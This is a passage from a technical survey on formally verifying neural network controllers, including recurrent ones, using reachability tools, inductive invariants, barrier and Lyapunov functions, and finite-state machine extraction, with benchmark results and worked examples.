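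The 2025 edition used the same 12 benchmarks. One of its five tools, NNV, can analyze recurrent networks, but no benchmark required this. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the following proof times, in seconds, for three of the other tools.

| Plant | Numbers in its state | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
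| Quadrotor | 12 | 30 | 3,485 | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 | 2,399 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 423 | 129 | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.0 | 21 | 5.2 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |

In 2026 CORA reached the same verdict as the year before on all 23 of its test cases, at similar speed.

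The quadrotor check covers 50 control steps (five seconds), five times as many as the longest Lunar Lander check with a recurrent controller. But six of the 12 numbers that describe the quadrotor's state start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region one hundredth as wide in each direction.

Verification can fail even when the state is small. The state in the docking problem has only four numbers, yet no tool in 2025 verified the problem for the full starting region, which spans 36 metres in each direction. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's over-approximation of the reachable states grew uncontrollably.

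The two robot controllers have the same architecture. The organisers trained one in the standard way, on individual states, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the one trained on sets about 200 times faster. An engineer who intends to verify a controller should therefore think about verification before training it.

### Splitting the problem in the middle of a run

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that searches for a proof over the whole loop at once. CLIPPER connects one copy of the controller and plant per step and passes linear bounds through all of them. A bound on the state at step 30 can therefore still be a formula in the starting state, which preserves the connection between the plant's motion and the controller's response. For curved functions in the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, CLIPPER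 computes one plane above the function and one below it.

If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the problem in two, a strategy called branch-and-bound that mixed-integer solvers also use. CLIPPER can split the input range of a single unit in the controller, or the range of a plant variable at the start or at a later step. It chooses the split that it estimates will tighten the bound most. On two benchmarks, allowing splits in the middle of a run made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region, with the same number of pieces.

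Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, with time divided into discrete steps. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those, while CORA proved it in five. The paper counts ten problems as solved by CLIPPER because CLIPPER also computed reachable sets for the four in which the property fails.

On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds, while two older tools that use mixed-integer linear programs took 12 and 111 seconds. On a simple model of a car, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER was slower because it reports its sets as boxes, which grow when the true set rotates, as in the rotating network. Neither tool could handle the quadrotor or docking, although CORA had verified the competition's quadrotor problem, which uses continuous time.

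With the same network, the competition's single pendulum meets or violates its requirement depending only on how the model treats time. CORA and three other tools proved that the pendulum meets the requirement if the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves continuously. The tool immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously too, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues found that the requirement also fails in their discrete version.

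### Several control periods at once

Another approach divides the plant's states into a grid of cells and computes which cells the loop can reach from each one. After every step, the program rounds the reachable set outward to whole cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* reduces the resulting error by unrolling two or three control periods and rounding only at the end.

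Since nobody can list all the images the controllers' cameras might take, the researchers trained a second network to generate an image for any plant state. A proof covers only the images this network can generate.

In the first experiment, an aircraft had to follow the center of a taxiway. A 128 × 128 grid divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into cells. An earlier method bounded the steering command for each cell and then calculated the aircraft's motion separately. Once its sets stopped changing, they covered 661 cells. Keeping the connection between position and steering reduced this to 383, and unrolling two periods reduced it to 240.

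In the second, harder experiment, a car had to brake before it hit a stationary vehicle. The grid had 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. When the program analysed one control period at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even where the car was almost stationary and nearly 60 metres away. At 0.3 metres per second, a car moves only 1.5 centimetres in a control period of 0.05 seconds, but if that takes it across the edge of a cell, the program has to include the whole next cell. Over many periods, this rounding can extend the car's computed range of positions all the way to the obstacle.

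Unrolling two periods proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. With more than three periods, the combined network was too large to analyze in a practical time.

Slowing the controller down helped more. When it acted 5 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moved further between roundings. But braking was slightly worse, with simulations finding a failure in 4.4% more cells. A designer who can choose the control rate might accept that in exchange for a proof.

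### What a memory would add

In principle, these tools could also check a recurrent controller if an engineer moved its memory into the plant. At each step, the network would receive the observation and the old hidden state, and return an action and a new hidden state, which the plant would store and pass back at the next step. The tool would then be checking a memoryless controller that steers a plant with a larger state. Adding the 16 hidden numbers of Eschmann and colleagues' drone controller would give the competition's quadrotor 28 state variables instead of 12. No benchmark in either edition tests such a loop, so the added difficulty has to be estimated from how the tools work.

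Grids would suffer most, because ten slices per hidden number would multiply the taxiing experiment's 16,384 cells by 10^16.

Tools that split the starting region would do better at first, because a controller normally starts with its hidden state at zero, which adds nothing to split. The ranges of the hidden state's values widen later, as different observations change them in different ways. CLIPPER could split these ranges in the middle of a run, but it would have 16 more variables to choose from at every step.

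The amount of computation would also depend heavily on how an engineer describes the memory update. CLIPPER encloses a curved plant function of n variables over a box with 2^n corners. If the engineer wrote each new hidden number as one function of the 16 old ones and the drone's 22 observations, the box would have 2^38 corners, or about 275 billion. If the update stays in the network part, CLIPPER can break it into weighted sums and curves of one variable. A gated recurrent unit also multiplies numbers, but only two at a time, so the boxes for those products have four corners.

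Precision is the other concern. CLIPPER's default mode computes a separate range for each state variable after every step. For a controller with memory, this would bring back the cart's false alarm, because the ranges no longer show which hidden state goes with which position. The slower mode, which keeps formulas in terms of the starting state, would avoid this. For CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, Akinwande and colleagues believe the difficulty grows with the number of state variables. They cite its failures on an airplane with 12 variables and a rotating body with 6.

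### Repairing a controller that fails

If a check fails, an engineer can retrain the controller, but this may introduce new failures elsewhere. Forbidding the last action before the failure may not help either, since a car that is already going too fast will hit the obstacle however hard it brakes. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses the reachable sets to find where the controller has to act differently.

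ReachECO works on memoryless controllers that divide the plant's states into cells and take one fixed action in each. Since the action in each cell is known, ReachECO only has to over-approximate the plant's motion. The researchers used networks that are trained in the ordinary way but can be converted exactly into a digital circuit.

The program tracks boxes of reachable states forward until one of them leads to a bad state. It then looks for another action in that box that avoids the failure. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leads only to boxes with a safe action. With each further step back, it must plan one step further ahead. It also records losing states, from which no action can prevent a later failure, and treats them as bad from then on.

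Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If it finds no solution, the program goes back further. After each repair, it recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the modelled system. If the procedure tries every action and the solver has enough time, it also finds a repair whenever the over-approximation can verify one. In practice, they limited the actions to keep the search manageable.

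They first repaired five cruise-control networks. In each case the reachable set eventually stopped growing, so the guarantee has no time limit. For a smaller starting region, the average running time was 163 seconds when the program did not record losing states, 29 seconds when it recorded them as it found them, and 3 seconds when it was given them all in advance. On a larger region, again with the losing states known, ReachECO changed about 8% of the cells, while retraining on the failures until the controller passed changed 97%.

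For spacecraft docking, the researchers used a larger starting region than the competition's and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it docked. ReachECO certified all three of their controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, less than 0.001% of its cells. Before the repair, only 76% of the third controller's simulated runs from the starting region were safe. These results do not solve the competition's problem, because its controller is a different network that remains unverified, but they suggest that a controller designed for verification can be much easier to certify.

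In the third experiment, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs almost never entered some of these cells. The simulations may have missed a rare failure, or the over-approximation may have caused a false alarm. In either case, the repair makes certification possible, but it may change actions that were already safe.

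Extending this to a recurrent controller would be difficult. The right correction could depend on the hidden state as well as the plant's state, so each cell would have to cover a range of both. Changing one action would also change the observations that follow, and could lead the controller into hidden states it had never reached. Even for controllers without memory, Kresse and colleagues consider plants with more state variables the most important remaining challenge.

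## Proving safety for every step with invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds when the controller starts and that, whenever it holds before a step, still holds afterwards. It therefore holds after the first step, then after the second, and so on for as long as the controller runs. Checking it takes only one copy of the network, because a proof about a single step covers a run of any length.

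### One step instead of many

The one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues adds each input, a number between −3 and 3, to its cell and replaces a negative sum with 0. One invariant is that the cell holds at most 3(t − 1) before step t. This is true before the first step, when the cell holds 0. If it is true before step t, the next input brings the cell to at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit before step t + 1. The cell therefore holds at most 12 before the fifth step, so the fifth output cannot reach 16.

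Because this limit rises with t, it proves safety only up to a horizon. A network that gradually forgets allows a stronger result:

s_t = max(0, 0.5·s_{t-1} + x_t)

Here the invariant is that the cell's value never exceeds 6. The value starts at 0, and if it is at most 6 before a step, it is at most 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6 afterwards. A finite unrolling can't establish this bound for every step. For example, unrolling the network into five copies lets us prove that the first five outputs are at most 5.8125, but gives no bound on the sixth.

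A check that begins in the middle of a run needs a starting set that includes every memory value the network could have by then, and the invariant, the interval from 0 to 6, is such a set. An upper limit of 7 would also work, since 0.5 × 7 + 3 = 6.5, and the spare 0.5 leaves room for rounding errors.

A condition can be true at every step even though induction can't prove it directly. For example, the leaky cell never holds a value between 7 and 8, because it never exceeds 6. But a cell holding 9 also satisfies this condition, and an input of 3 then takes it to 7.5. The induction fails because the condition doesn't rule out 9, even though the network never reaches it. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The proof needs a stronger condition, such as "at most 6", that excludes the bad states and still holds after any step if it held before. No algorithm can find such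 a condition for every safe network, because that algorithm could then be used to decide reachability.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues automated the search in a tool called RnnVerify. It converts the recurrent network into a feed-forward "snapshot" network of almost the same size, which represents a single time step of a run. Each memory cell becomes an ordinary input, m. The tool also adds an input t for the step number, which appears only in constraints such as m ≤ 3(t − 1).

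A verifier for feed-forward networks then answers two queries:

- To check the invariant, it assumes that m is at most 3(t − 1) and the new input is between −3 and 3, and searches for a case in which the cell's new value exceeds 3t.
- To check safety, it makes the same assumptions, with t between 1 and 5, and searches for an output of 16 or more.

If neither search finds a counterexample, the network is safe up to the horizon. If only the safety query finds one, it may be spurious, because the real network's memory might never hold that value at that time.

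RnnVerify proposes the candidate invariants itself, using a template with two unknown slopes:

α_l·(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u·(t − 1)

For a single cell, the tool finds the slope α_u by binary search. Suppose the search on the toy network starts between 0 and 8. The first slope tried, 4, gives a valid invariant, but it allows the cell to hold 16 before the fifth step, and therefore an unsafe output of 19. The tool then tries 2, which is too low because the first input can already take the cell to 3. The next attempt, 3, passes both queries. Any slope from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 would have worked. If the search fails, either the network is unsafe or it needs an invariant of a different shape, and the tool cannot determine which.

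The search is harder when several cells affect one another. The following example is adapted from the paper, with inputs between −3 and 3 and a horizon of three steps:

a_t = max(0, a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} − x_t)

b_t = max(0, b_{t-1} − a_{t-1} + x_t)

Suppose the tool tries an upper slope of 8 for a and 0 for b. The proof for a succeeds, because 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is at most 8t. The proof for b fails, because the first input can take b to 3. Raising b's slope to 3 fixes that proof but breaks the one for a, which relied on b being at most 0. The bounds now allow a to be 16 and b to be 6 before the third step, so an input of −3 could bring a to 25, above its limit of 24. Raising a's slope to 9 fixes this, but a horizon of 20 steps would require a slope of 60 for a.

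RnnVerify therefore solves for all the slopes in a layer at once with a mixed-integer linear program that keeps the upper and lower limits close together. The solver either returns a valid invariant or shows that none of this form exists. The program covers every time step but only one layer of the network, and solving it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If the invariant is too loose to prove safety, the tool reruns the solver to find slightly tighter slopes.

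### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on the speaker-recognition networks that Tran and colleagues later reused, checking whether the same small changes to the inputs could make the network choose the runner-up speaker. On a small network with a horizon of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. Both tools had judged this network robust in all the shorter tests, but the counterexamples Tran and colleagues found put that verdict in doubt.

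The main experiment used six larger networks, 25 inputs and every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left 931 inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it proved robust for each network.

| Memory cells | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
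| One layer of 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers of 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One layer of 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| A layer of 4 and a layer of 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| Two layers of 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| One layer of 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The success rate falls with length because the template is a straight line through zero. In the leaky network, the first input can take the cell to 3, so the slope must be at least 3. Before step 100, the template then allows a value of 297, although the cell never exceeds 6. A constant limit would fit much better, but the template doesn't include one. Jacoby and colleagues report the same pattern in their trained networks, where the limits kept rising although the real values usually grew little.

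Many of the inconclusive cases are therefore probably safe. For the network with one layer of eight cells, Tran and colleagues proved 17 cases at 20 steps using star sets, while RnnVerify proved two. RnnVerify's main advantage is that its queries stay the same size at any horizon.

Candidates can also come from tracking sets of states. Jacoby and colleagues cite a method that does this for recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, such as decision-making experiments from neuroscience. It computes flat-sided shapes called polytopes and looks for one that the network's state never leaves. In the leaky network, the computed intervals end at 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and never stop growing. A program can instead guess a larger interval, such as 0 to 8. One step maps that interval into 0 to 7, which lies inside it, so the guess is an invariant. If the guess also contains bad states, the program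 has to try a tighter shape. If it can't find one, the network's safety is again undecided.

### Induction over several steps

Another option, k-induction, keeps the original condition but uses more of the past. The condition must hold for the first k steps from the start, and any k consecutive states that satisfy it, beginning anywhere, must lead to another state that does.

For example, if the leaky cell can't hold more than 100, k-induction can prove that it never holds a value between 7 and 8. To enter that range, the cell must have held more than 8 one step earlier, more than 10 two steps earlier, and, going further back, more than 14, 22, 38, 70 and 134. A value above 134 is impossible, so k = 7 is enough. Without the limit, no value of k would work, because the sequence could always have started from a larger number. The user supplies only the property and the program raises k, but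 each increase adds another copy of the network.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied this method to learned controllers with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between searching for a failure within k steps of the start and attempting a proof by k-induction, increasing k until one succeeds or time runs out. A counterexample to the induction step counts as a failure only if it begins in a real starting state.

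One of the controllers, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has one layer of 48 ReLUs and no hidden state. Its memory is a window containing three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. Each step adds new measurements and drops the oldest, so consecutive windows share nine of ten entries, and the tool uses this overlap to narrow the search. A window is easier to verify than a hidden state because engineers know what each number means and no number stays in the window for more than ten steps.

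Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent. Their tool searched for any two consecutive decisions under these conditions, starting from any state, that both failed to raise the rate. It took a few seconds to show that no such pair exists, so at least one of every two consecutive decisions raises the rate, however long the run. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions remain poor required sequences of five decisions (k = 5) and took about 4.5 hours. An earlier version of the tool, which only searched a fixed number of steps from the start, could not prove either property.

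They also verified Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. They proved that Pensieve lowers the resolution before the download ends if conditions are poor, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The proof needed only k = 1 and took about 20 minutes.

whiRL 2.0 can also search for invariants with some human help. The user chooses the output property and the relevant quantities, and the tool finds a limit by binary search. For example, earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate even in excellent conditions. Within seconds, the tool found a limit on how large this mistaken reduction can be. The limit applies to every decision made in such conditions, so it needs no induction over time.

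A similar search exposed differences between several copies of Aurora that had reached similar scores on the same training data. The researchers looked for cases in which a copy failed to slow down on a congested network. Some copies failed only when past measurements differed by at least a factor of two. For others, failure depended on the absolute size of the measurements.

### Barrier functions

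The invariants so far are limits on individual numbers. A barrier function B can describe more complicated regions by assigning a number to each state. In the simplest version, B is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every bad state, and it never increases from one step to the next, so the system can't reach a bad state.

For the leaky network, let every value of 7 or more be bad. A suitable barrier is

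B(s) = max(0, s − 6)

The function B is 0 at the start and at least 1 in the bad states. If the cell's value is at most 6, it stays at most 6, so B stays at 0. If the value is higher, its distance above 6 at least halves at each step. For a controller in a closed loop, B must depend on both the plant's state and the hidden state.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier from a general class based on k-induction. So if a search for a barrier fails, either the system is unsafe or the search didn't consider the right function.

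One way to widen the search is to use a neural network as the barrier. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one on sampled states, then uses a solver to check the conditions for every state. If the solver finds a violation, it is added to the training data and the network is retrained. The loop ends when the solver proves that the conditions hold or when someone stops it.

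These barriers may also rise temporarily. With k = 3, for example, B may increase by up to a fixed amount ε in each step, as long as it is no higher after any three steps than it was before them. To compensate, B must exceed 2ε in every bad state. Allowing temporary rises makes it easier to find a barrier for a system that swings back and forth before settling.

Wooding and colleagues reconstruct the plant's motion without its exact equations. They use a single recorded run, which must be free of noise, and a list that includes every kind of term that could occur in the equations. They treat the system as a whole and do not test a recurrent controller.

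### Lyapunov functions over the plant and the memory

A barrier shows that a system avoids bad states, while a Lyapunov function shows that the system settles at a target. The Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step.

Suppose a cart is p metres to the right of a marker and its controller remembers a distance h. At each step, the controller moves the cart left by half of h and replaces h with the cart's position before the move:

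p_t = p_{t-1} − 0.5·h_{t-1}

h_t = p_{t-1}

If the cart is on the marker with h = 2, it moves a metre away, so no function of position alone can be a Lyapunov function. But the following function of position and memory works:

V(p, h) = p² + (p − h)²

| Step | Position p | Memory h | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

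V halves at every step from any starting point, so the cart always settles on the marker. The halving also gives a safety guarantee. If V starts at 4 or less, it stays at 4 or less, and since p² is never larger than V, the cart never strays more than 2 metres from the marker.

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, search for functions of this kind for recurrent controllers. Like the cart's V, their function is a weighted sum of squares and products of the plant's state and the hidden state. To make the search tractable, they replace each ReLU or hyperbolic tangent with the region between two straight lines through zero, with slopes 0 and 1. The requirement that V fall for every function in this region then becomes a linear matrix inequality, a type of convex constraint that solvers handle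 well. Any V the solver finds proves stability. If it finds none, the controller may still be stable, because the region also contains functions that the network doesn't use and the proof may need a more complicated V.

Gu and colleagues enforce this condition during training. After each ordinary update, their method moves the weights to the nearest values it can prove stable. They compared this method with ordinary training on six tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and regulating the frequency of a power grid. Controllers trained with the condition steered the system to the target in all six tasks. Without the condition, some runs diverged in five of the tasks. The exception was keeping a vehicle in its lane, where the vehicle is stable even without a controller. The guarantee requires a linear model of the plant and limits on how far the real plant departs from it.

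A controller often cannot stabilize a system from every starting point. For example, a weak motor may be unable to lift a pendulum that has fallen too far, whatever the controller does. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) therefore develops conditions that guarantee stability only from a region around the target. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) tries to make stability conditions less strict by using constraints specific to the ReLU and analyzing several steps together.

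### Gated networks

The drone controller of Eschmann and colleagues is a gated recurrent unit, which doesn't fit this approach directly. The matrix inequalities assume that a network consists of a linear part and fixed curves that each act on one number, but a gate multiplies two changing numbers. Hilgert and Schwung designed a modified gated network that does fit in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (2025). They report that it predicts about as accurately as standard gated networks on a NASA benchmark. In their boiler example, however, the network estimates a quantity that the plant's sensors don't measure, and a conventional controller controls the boiler.

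Researchers have mainly studied the stability of standard gated networks on their own. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Input-to-state stability means that bounded inputs produce only bounded hidden states. The stricter incremental version bounds the distance between two runs by the differences in their starting states and inputs. It is closely related to contraction, under which the influence of earlier states fades.

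Known conditions on the weights guarantee these properties for LSTMs and gated recurrent units, but Hilgert and Schwung consider these conditions conservative because they rely on worst-case limits. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the condition for LSTMs by first finding a set that the network's state never leaves, so the proof can use tighter limits.

A stable network does not guarantee a safe closed loop. For example, a controller that always applies full throttle is stable as a network but may still drive the vehicle into a wall.

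### Learning the controller and its proof together

Several recent methods train the controller and a Lyapunov function together, then check the result with a verifier that works on the network itself. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) does this for controllers that can't observe the plant's full state. The memory in these systems is an explicit estimate of that state, which a second network corrects after each observation. The Lyapunov function depends on the plant's real state and the error in the estimate.

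Training uses gradient descent to search for states where the function V fails to fall, and adjusts all the networks to remove these failures. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, then checks every state in a box. For each state, either V must fall by a fixed fraction and the next state must remain in the box, or V must already be above a chosen limit, which places the state outside the region that the guarantee covers. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box. For the simulated drone that Yang and colleagues studied, training under this stricter requirement always left violations.

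Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose controller observes only its angle, and 8.9 hours for a drone that moves in two dimensions and measures distances along six laser beams. The guarantee covers an unknown starting state but not wind or other disturbances during the run.

The controller in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) is closer to an ordinary recurrent controller. It has eight ReLUs and two hidden numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. It balances a pendulum against a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque. The proof covers the pendulum's angle and speed and the two hidden numbers, and it limits how strongly the disturbance can affect the motion. The table gives the area of the certified region of angles and speeds, in radians times radians per second.

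| Method | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Same controller and function, checked with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Same controller, retrained function | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Retrained controller and function | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The certified area grew by a factor of 78, mostly because the check used the real curves instead of the regions around them. This change alone gave a factor of 51 with the same controller and function. The matrix inequality had therefore missed a large area where the original controller worked well.

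A gradient-based search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, slightly more than the 12.5 that the verifier could prove. It is unknown whether the guarantee holds between 12.5 and 13.1. Junnarkar and colleagues count an angle and speed as certified if at least one hidden state makes the combination safe, so a controller that starts with an empty memory may have a smaller certified area. The check also leaves out a tiny region around the target.

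In a second experiment, the motor's effect could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The matrix inequality certified an area of 0.80. Training the controller and function together raised this to 8.1 in just under two hours.

Training can also make the final proof easier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes certified training, which includes the verifier's own bounds in the training objective. A certificate must hold at every point in the region, whereas ordinary training can tolerate a few errors on test data. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) outlines a two-stage method for the recurrent controllers of Gu and colleagues. The method would first train the controller on sampled states and then enforce the matrix inequality.

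Size remains the main obstacle for branch-and-bound methods, because they divide the space of plant and memory states. The largest system that Yang and colleagues verified with incomplete observations has eight numbers in its joint state, while the drone controller's hidden state alone has 16.

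## Replacing the network with a finite-state machine

A recurrent network can have far too many hidden states to list and still use its memory in only a few ways. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a network with a hidden state of 32 numbers to play the video game Pong, then built a machine with three states that played equally well. Such a machine, called a Moore machine, has a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every state and observation. Engineers can connect it to a finite model of the plant and apply ordinary model checking. With three controller states and a million plant states, the checker has at most three million combinations to visit, and the resulting proof covers runs of any length. The hard part is finding a machine that behaves like the network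 and showing that it does.

### Dividing up the hidden space

The oldest approach cuts the hidden space into cells and treats each cell as one state. The leaky network from the previous section, s_t = max(0, 0.5·s_{t-1} + x_t), has inputs between −3 and 3. Suppose values of 7 or more are bad, and the cells run from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 8. An input of 3 takes a value just under 4 to almost 5, which lies in the second cell. That cell contains bad values, so the model checker reports a failure. The counterexample is spurious because the real network starts at 0, and an input of 3 takes it only to 3. The program then splits the second cell at 7. If the current value is below 7, the next is below 0.5 × 7 + 3 = 6.5, so no transition from these cells leads to a bad cell and the network is safe for runs of any length.

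Model checkers use this same refinement loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, on other systems. It is sound here because the table contains every possible move from any point in a cell. Finding all those moves takes a lot of computation when there are many hidden numbers, and the drone controller's grid of 10^16 cells is far too large.

As a shortcut, extraction methods usually follow the network from its starting state and let the first hidden state they find in a cell stand for the whole cell. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles did this in 1996 for networks with 8 hidden numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the same method on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), splitting the range of each hidden number into only two parts. Their smallest networks still had 2^50 cells. The program had not finished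 after 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states, yet they could process almost none of the 1,000-symbol test sequences. They were often more than 99% accurate on the sequences they could process, perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had its own cell.

Clustering the hidden states avoids the need for a grid. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a program records the hidden states that occur while the network processes many sequences and groups nearby ones together. It then counts the transitions between groups, keeps the frequent ones and merges groups that behave identically. The user chooses the number of groups, so it doesn't grow with the size of the network. Discarding rare transitions is reasonable when the goal is to find out what rule the network has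 learned, but it is dangerous in a safety check because a failure may depend on a rare transition.

### When the machine is an artefact

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, objected that extraction can produce finite-state descriptions that are illusions. He blamed sensitivity to initial conditions and the use of discrete measurements. A network with one hidden number between 0 and 1, and no inputs, shows both problems:

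h_t = 2·h_{t-1} − 4·max(0, h_{t-1} − 0.5)

Starting from 0.30, the network produces 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, and continues alternating between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. If a program labels values below 0.5 "low" and the rest "high", it will extract a small machine that is never low twice in a row. But starting from 0.31, the network produces 0.62, 0.76, 0.48, 0.96, 0.08 and 0.16, and the last two values are both low. The small initial difference doubled at almost every step until the two runs separated. The extracted machine also depends on where the program draws the boundary. If the boundary were 0.2, every value in the run from 0.30 would be high, and the machine would have a single state.

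Wang and colleagues answered the objection with experiments on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as "never three zeros in a row". The initial values of the hidden layer had very little effect on extraction. Extraction was also stable for second-order networks, whose updates multiply hidden values by inputs. An earlier study, *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, also found that networks trained on short strings behaved like finite automata on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

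These results are reassuring about networks that have learned a finite-state task, but a controller's task may not be finite-state. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn languages no finite automaton can process. Even the one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues can count if its inputs are 1 and −1, whereas any machine with 100 states must use the same state for two of the counts from 0 to 100. Kolen's objection is weakest for a contracting network, because small differences between its hidden states shrink instead of doubling.

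### Learning a machine by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues use L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an unknown machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the unknown machine accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, asks for a sequence it gets wrong.

Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of ones. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the machine needs at least two states. The network accepts "0" and "11", like the empty string, and rejects "10", like "1". L\* records these answers in a table and proposes a machine with two states. In longer examples, L\* also tries adding continuations to the sequences. If two sequences had looked the same, but the network accepts one and rejects the other after the same continuation is added, L\* creates a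 new state.

The program can answer a membership query by running the network, but no general method can answer equivalence queries. Bollig's undecidability result rules one out even for comparing a network with a one-state machine that rejects everything.

Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the answer with a second machine, which they build by dividing the hidden space into cells. If the two machines disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on it. If the L\* machine is wrong, the program returns the sequence to L\* as a counterexample; otherwise it splits a cell. The first split can create about a thousand cells, so that the method doesn't stop too early with a machine that is too simple. Each later split adds only one, however many hidden numbers the network has. Every counterexample is real, and every state in the final L\* machine reflects an actual difference in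 the network's behaviour, which partly answers Kolen. However, both machines can still be wrong about a sequence on which they agree.

The researchers trained gated recurrent units with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units per layer to imitate random ten-state machines that read sequences built from three symbols. They then extracted a finite-state machine from each of nine networks, within 30 seconds per network. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. On average, the machines agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time, even on sequences of 1,000 symbols. In a wider set of 54 experiments, 36 recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on. One stopped at a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

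The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net". No small machine fitted this network. L\* proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

L\* needs a finite list of possible observations, which limits its use for controllers. The drone controller receives 22 numbers at each step. Rounding each to one of three levels would give 3^22, or about 31 billion, different observations, and L\* would have to query each one in every state.

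### Checking the property while learning

Most of what L\* learns may have nothing to do with safety. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) save effort by checking each machine against the required property as soon as L\* proposes it. The user writes the property as an automaton that accepts every permitted sequence.

1. L\* questions the network until it can propose a machine.
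2. A model checker searches for a sequence that the machine accepts but the property forbids.
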